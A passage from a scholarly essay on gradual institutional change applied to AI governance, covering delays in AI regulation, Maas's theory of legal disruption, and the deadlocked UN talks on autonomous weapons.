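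A time limit could reverse that advantage. If a three-year override lapsed, state laws would apply again, and companies that wanted to keep the override would have to win a new vote instead of blocking one.

### When incumbents win

Both tables predict how a rule will change, and neither includes the case where a rule keeps working as before. Capoccia's main objection is similar. He argues that theorists of gradual change have studied reformers closely but given too little attention to how institutions help incumbents resist them.

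Categories that many connected laws share are one source of resistance to change. Judges and officials risk their reputations if they depart from categories that the public accepts. Since 1949, German law has distinguished legitimate politics from threats to the "liberal-democratic fundamental order". The same distinction governs party bans, limits on assembly and the vetting of civil servants, and it has survived repeated public controversy.

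Incumbents can also control timing. Public anger is usually brief, so they can wait until it fades before acting. French governments in the 2000s responded to scandals over executive pay by referring the matter to industry committees, and companies avoided any substantial binding limits. *Continuity Agents, Institutionally-Embedded Political Conflicts, and the Contingent Evolvement of Gradual Change* (Mandelkern and Koreh, 2016) describes two gradual welfare reforms in Israel that ran into organised resistance. One stalled and the other was completely reversed.

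Congress may have followed this pattern for a while. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed AI licences and new regulatory agencies. At a hearing in May 2025, the chair of another committee wanted to remove restraints on the industry. But R Street attributes the shift more to competition with China and a new president than to fading interest, and by September 2026 the willingness to regulate had returned.

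Mahoney and Thelen have a partial reply. They don't claim that change is inevitable, and they hold that stability takes continuous political work. They describe opportunists as a major source of inertia, because people who can profit from a rule as it stands rarely fight it. One could also count control over timing as a veto, which would keep their variables, but the table still could not predict whether a rule will change at all.

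Delaying reform keeps a rule's effects stable only while circumstances stay the same. If incumbents stall an update to a law on AI hiring software while the software changes quickly, the likely result is drift. Capoccia notes that controlling the timing of reform has something in common with drift.

### Neglect or restraint

Some legal scholars think legislators should usually wait. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), argues that general rules on fraud, injury and contracts do not depend on a particular technology, and that courts can adapt them case by case. Legislators, by contrast, have to guess how a technology will develop, and large companies help to write the rules. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, for example, the small platform Bluesky left the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

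Dickinson also argues that specific rules go out of date because agencies find them so burdensome to update, and uses this as a reason against new legislation. This is an argument about drift, and Hacker's table supports it, since he expects drift where a rule is precise and hard to amend. A legislature that writes precise rules for AI therefore needs an easy way to update them, as the AI Act has for its compute threshold.

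The case for general law is weaker on speed and coverage. Courts act only when somebody sues, usually after the harm is done. Mobley waited more than a year for a ruling that only let his case continue. Lawsuits also work badly for harms that are spread thinly over many people, or so large that no company could pay for them. Dickinson's history of panics over novels, comic books and video games is a good reason to distrust early alarm, but those are a poor guide to a technology that can cause physical harm on a large scale.

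Choosing to wait is also different from being unable to act. The European Union postponed its requirements openly, gave reasons and set new dates. In Congress, many members wanted a law but could not agree on one, so the absence of a statute is not evidence that they chose restraint.

Dickinson's argument does not justify a broad override of state law either. Most American injury and contract law is state law. If Congress blocked injury and contract lawsuits as well as new state AI statutes, it would remove much of the general law that is supposed to make those statutes unnecessary.

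## Maas's account of how AI changes international law

International law is usually harder to update than domestic law, because no legislature can outvote a state that refuses to agree. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar at the Institute for Law & AI, has been writing since 2019 about how AI affects international law. He starts from the technology and asks how it affects the rules and the ways states make and enforce them, whereas Mahoney and Thelen start from political actors and ask how they change rules.

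*International Law Does Not Compute* (Maas 2019) separates a technology's direct effects, such as making new behaviour possible, from indirect ones, such as shifting incentives or values. International law may develop to accommodate AI, AI may take over some of the law's functions, or parts of the law may erode. Maas thought states could in principle fix many of the problems by developing the law. In practice, he expected damage to key areas of the law, because its gaps would be hard to close and AI's strategic uses would weaken powerful states' reasons for complying.

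In his doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, and the book that grew out of it, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), Maas calls AI's effects on the law itself "governance disruption". He studies them together with changes in AI's uses and effects, and with changes in the "regime complex", the overlapping institutions that deal with AI without a clear hierarchy.

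### Moving targets and overlapping institutions

Maas advises regulators to target the social changes that AI makes possible rather than the technology itself. *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas’ Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) describes the four levels Maas distinguishes: computing techniques, the capabilities they produce, the applications of those capabilities, and the effects on society. For example, a neural network is a technique, recognising a face in a crowd is a capability, police use of facial recognition at a demonstration is an application, and people staying away from demonstrations is an effect. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review essay on the book, reports that Maas doubts that bans on techniques work, because most techniques also have harmless uses.

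A rule that names a technique or a number also needs frequent updates. Maas's *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'* mentions the American thresholds for what counted as a supercomputer. Officials revised them six times in under a decade, from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2001. These revisions kept the scheme as a whole from drifting, which is an encouraging precedent for the AI Act's compute threshold.

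The regime complex for AI is large, but states participate in it unevenly. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred states were party to none. Most of these initiatives add to older institutions without replacing them, so the regime complex is largely a product of layering. Maas thinks that such a system adapts better than a single world institution would, since states can try different approaches. Critics reply, as Rayón-Viña notes, that powerful actors can pick the forum that suits them.

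### Development, displacement and destruction

*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, by Liu, Maas and colleagues, defines the three forms of disruption more fully. It starts with the "disruptive moment", when existing law no longer fits what people can do. An invention may cause such a moment by making possible something that people already wanted. Other moments come later, when somebody notices a further use for the invention or puts it to that use. Legal problems can therefore arise long after the invention, and may depend little on what the inventors intended.

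Legal development keeps the law's aims and methods and adapts its rules. Liu and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, list four problems that can make it necessary:

- A gap: no rule covers the new conduct.
- Uncertainty: it is unclear which rule applies. Regulators have variously classed cryptocurrencies as currencies, securities and commodities.
- Wrong scope: a rule covers too little or too much. Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, which leaves out ships without crews.
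- Obsolescence: a rule has lost its point. A ban on leaving a car unattended could become an example if cars drive themselves safely.

Legal displacement happens when AI automates or replaces legal practices. *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (Maas, 2021) describes three routes. AI could help to write rules and settle disputes, help to monitor and enforce compliance, or replace law with technical control, as when a drone's software keeps it out of prohibited airspace. Maas thought in 2019 that a large shift towards automated international law was unlikely. He has since suggested automating only the uncontested parts, and warns that states could distort a monitoring system's results by feeding it false data.

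In legal destruction, a body of law declines or breaks down. Rayón-Viña reports two causes from the book. First, political interests or conceptual difficulties can prevent states from adapting the law. Cyberweapons, for example, leave no clear physical signature for an arms control treaty to refer to. Second, states and others can use AI to undermine the law, for instance by systematically exploiting the weaknesses of international institutions.

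One technology can do all three at once. Liu and colleagues give the example of drones, which create a need for new rules on liability and no-fly zones, help police watch people, and help gangs smuggle drugs past the usual controls.

### How legal systems respond

Hopster and Maas (2023), in *The technology triad*, describe three ways a legal system can respond to a new technology. It can apply existing rules, often by analogy, as when lawyers treat an autonomous weapon like any other weapon. It can extend or modify them, or it can create new ones, as the European Union did with the AI Act.

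They also separate first-order problems, which existing norms can settle, from second-order problems, which call the norms themselves into question. When a self-driving car hits somebody, the problem is first-order if a court can decide who was negligent, but second-order if negligence makes no sense because no person was driving or could have foreseen the crash. This distinction helps identify gaps that look like drift, because a rule may fail even though officials have maintained it carefully.

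### The two schemes compared

Maas does not present his work as an extension of Streeck and Thelen's typology, and the comparison below is not his. In his summary of the dissertation, he lists technology regulation, international law and global governance studies as its sources, but not historical institutionalism. Neither Chesterman nor Rayón-Viña mentions the typology in reviewing the book, though the book has more than 3,000 footnotes and may cite it somewhere.

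| Term in Maas's work | Nearest kind of gradual change | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Applying existing rules | None, or conversion | Whether somebody turns the rule to a new end |
| Extending existing rules | Layering, displacement or conversion | Whether new text joins the old text, replaces it, or is absent |
| Creating new rules | Layering or displacement | Whether the old rules stay in force |
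| No response | Drift | Whether the rule's effect changed and officials neglected an available update |
| Legal displacement | No close match | Whether the rules change along with the practice |
| Legal destruction | Often the late stage of drift | Whether the law eroded through neglect |

Extension is the hardest term to place. Hopster and Maas's example is American copyright law, which restricts copying "by any method now known or later developed". If a court applies those words to a new kind of copying machine, the law's text and purpose stay the same. Congress wrote the clause to cover future machines, so this is ordinary application. Adding a protocol to a treaty would also be an extension, but it is layering.

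"Displacement" is the word most likely to mislead, because Mahoney and Thelen use it differently from Maas. For them it means that new rules replace old ones. If the members of an arms control treaty sent fewer inspectors and let software search satellite images for violations, Maas would call this legal displacement, but Mahoney and Thelen's typology would not count it as displacement because the treaty's rules would be the same. If the members repealed the treaty's list of banned weapons and adopted a longer one, that would be displacement in the typology, but Maas would call it legal development because states would still be governing weapons by treaty.

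Destruction is a result, and drift is one process that can lead to it, if states know that a treaty is losing its effect and refuse to update it. States can also destroy a treaty quickly by withdrawing from it. The typology does not fit this case well, because displacement requires new rules and a treaty that every state abandons may not be replaced. Exhaustion, from the 2005 list, has a more similar outcome, but its cause lies inside the institution, whereas the cause Maas describes is largely technological.

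### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets with little or no human control. Humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules apply to any weapon. In 2019, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons, affirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons.

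Hopster and Maas treat how to apply these rules as a first-order problem. A second-order problem arises if nobody can fairly be held responsible when the software chooses an unlawful target, because the law rests on the assumption that somebody can. Liu and colleagues add that advocates of the weapons expect them to follow humanitarian law better than soldiers do. On that view, the law is no longer a reason to object to the weapons, and using them might even become a moral duty.

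The CCW's members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017. Chesterman blames slow progress partly on disputes over what counts as an autonomous weapon and what "meaningful human control" requires. He also observes that states more able to deploy such weapons tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments.

Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* describes the experts' recent mandate as formulating elements of an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature". In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft text, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its chair told a UN preparatory meeting (UN, 2026).

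The CCW's members then met for a week in November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the members agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. In early December 2026 there was therefore still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons.

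This case is not yet drift, because there is no evidence that the effects of humanitarian law have changed. Such a change would occur if, for example, unlawful attacks for which a court could once have punished a commander now went unpunished. The rest of the evidence for drift is unusually good. Governments have discussed the problem for more than a decade, and some openly blocked a way forward that others had proposed. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike targets independently had been used in a few conflicts but not widely deployed. If they are widely deployed before 2028, the case could quickly become drift.

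Vetoes are strong and the rules on civilian harm leave much room for judgement, so the expected result is drift under Mahoney and Thelen's table and conversion under Hacker's. Hacker's may prove more accurate here, because a state that can block a new treaty usually cannot stop another state from reinterpreting the old rules. For instance, a military could argue that it meets the duty to distinguish civilians by choosing software with a low average error rate, even if nobody judges the individual attack. If other governments accepted this, the same words would permit more than before. Chesterman reports that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons out of sympathy for its cause. This is a sign of weaker resistance, but it does not by itself amount to conversion.

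A new protocol would be layering, and so would a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should consider such a treaty. States took this route with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. It avoids the veto, but the United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and they could stay out of a new one too.

Maas's framework draws attention to problems that analysts using the typology would miss. Liu and colleagues point out that liability for harm and chains of unexpected accidents are problems for self-driving cars as well as weapons. A solution confined to the law of war would leave them unsolved elsewhere. Analysts of gradual change usually follow one institution over time, so they would have less reason to look for a problem shared by treaties and traffic law.

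### Do old treaties become obsolete?

Hopster and Maas note the fear that deadlock will erode existing norms and leave behind obsolete treaties, or "jurisprudential space junk". They contrast this fear with an argument by the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr. New technologies often start a debate about whether existing international law covers them. According to Hopster and Maas, Eichensehr finds that several factors often lead states to settle the question by applying existing law rather than declaring a gap.

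The debate over autonomous weapons supports Eichensehr's argument so far. States agreed fairly early that humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and the main dispute is over whether to add to it. But her argument is about whether existing law covers a technology, and a treaty can cover a technology without having much effect on it. If investigators cannot find out why a weapon chose its target, the ban on attacking civilians still applies but is much harder to enforce. Eichensehr may therefore be right about most legal doubts while Maas is right about some treaties. Maas's 2019 prediction concerned both gaps in the law and powerful states' reasons for complying, and agreeing that the law applies does not give those states a reason to comply.

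Soft law consists of norms that states accept without making them binding. Hopster and Maas cite Brian Israel's work on how it can develop governance during "treaty stasis", when a treaty is stuck. Using soft law in this way is also layering, and it is easier than amending the treaty because states give up less.

New treaties carry risks too. Liu and colleagues recall that lawyers proposed a treaty on the centre of the Earth in the 1960s, and that there were attempts to regulate weather control in the 1970s. They warn that detailed treaties can tie the law to a fixed list of problems and make it less able to deal with others. A protocol that defined autonomy by today's software could start to drift soon after it entered into force. But states can succeed when they act early, as they did when they banned blinding laser weapons.

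### Who gains and who loses

Rayón-Viña praises Maas's diagnosis of governance disruption but finds that Maas treats the conflict over power only tangentially, saying little about who gains and loses from each reform or why those who profit from opacity and rapid change would accept limits. Chesterman makes a related objection, counting more than 400 uses of "we" in the book and arguing that states and companies with very different interests do not form a single "we".

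The criticism is fair, though it fits the 2019 article less well, because that article's pessimism depends on what powerful states stand to gain. The typology helps answer the criticism because it starts from the people who benefit from a rule or can block an update. In the case of autonomous weapons, the states developing them benefit from delay, and because decisions require consensus, they can prolong it without persuading anyone. Civilians in war zones, who bear much of the risk, have no vote.

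The typology is less helpful with Chesterman's main concern, the shift of power from governments to companies. He argues that a few firms decide which AI systems get built, when, and with what safeguards, although states can still restrict those firms' access to chips and markets. In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with human rights law, but only "call[ed] on" companies to respect human rights.

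Mahoney and Thelen mostly treat changes in circumstances as external to a rule and ask how people exploit them. An AI company can cause such a change, lobby over how the rule is updated, and write rules of its own. In early 2026 Anthropic was in a public dispute with the US Department of Defense after asking that its model Claude not be used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Such terms amount to a layer of private rules alongside humanitarian law. They depend on a contract rather than a treaty, so a government that dislikes them can look for another supplier.
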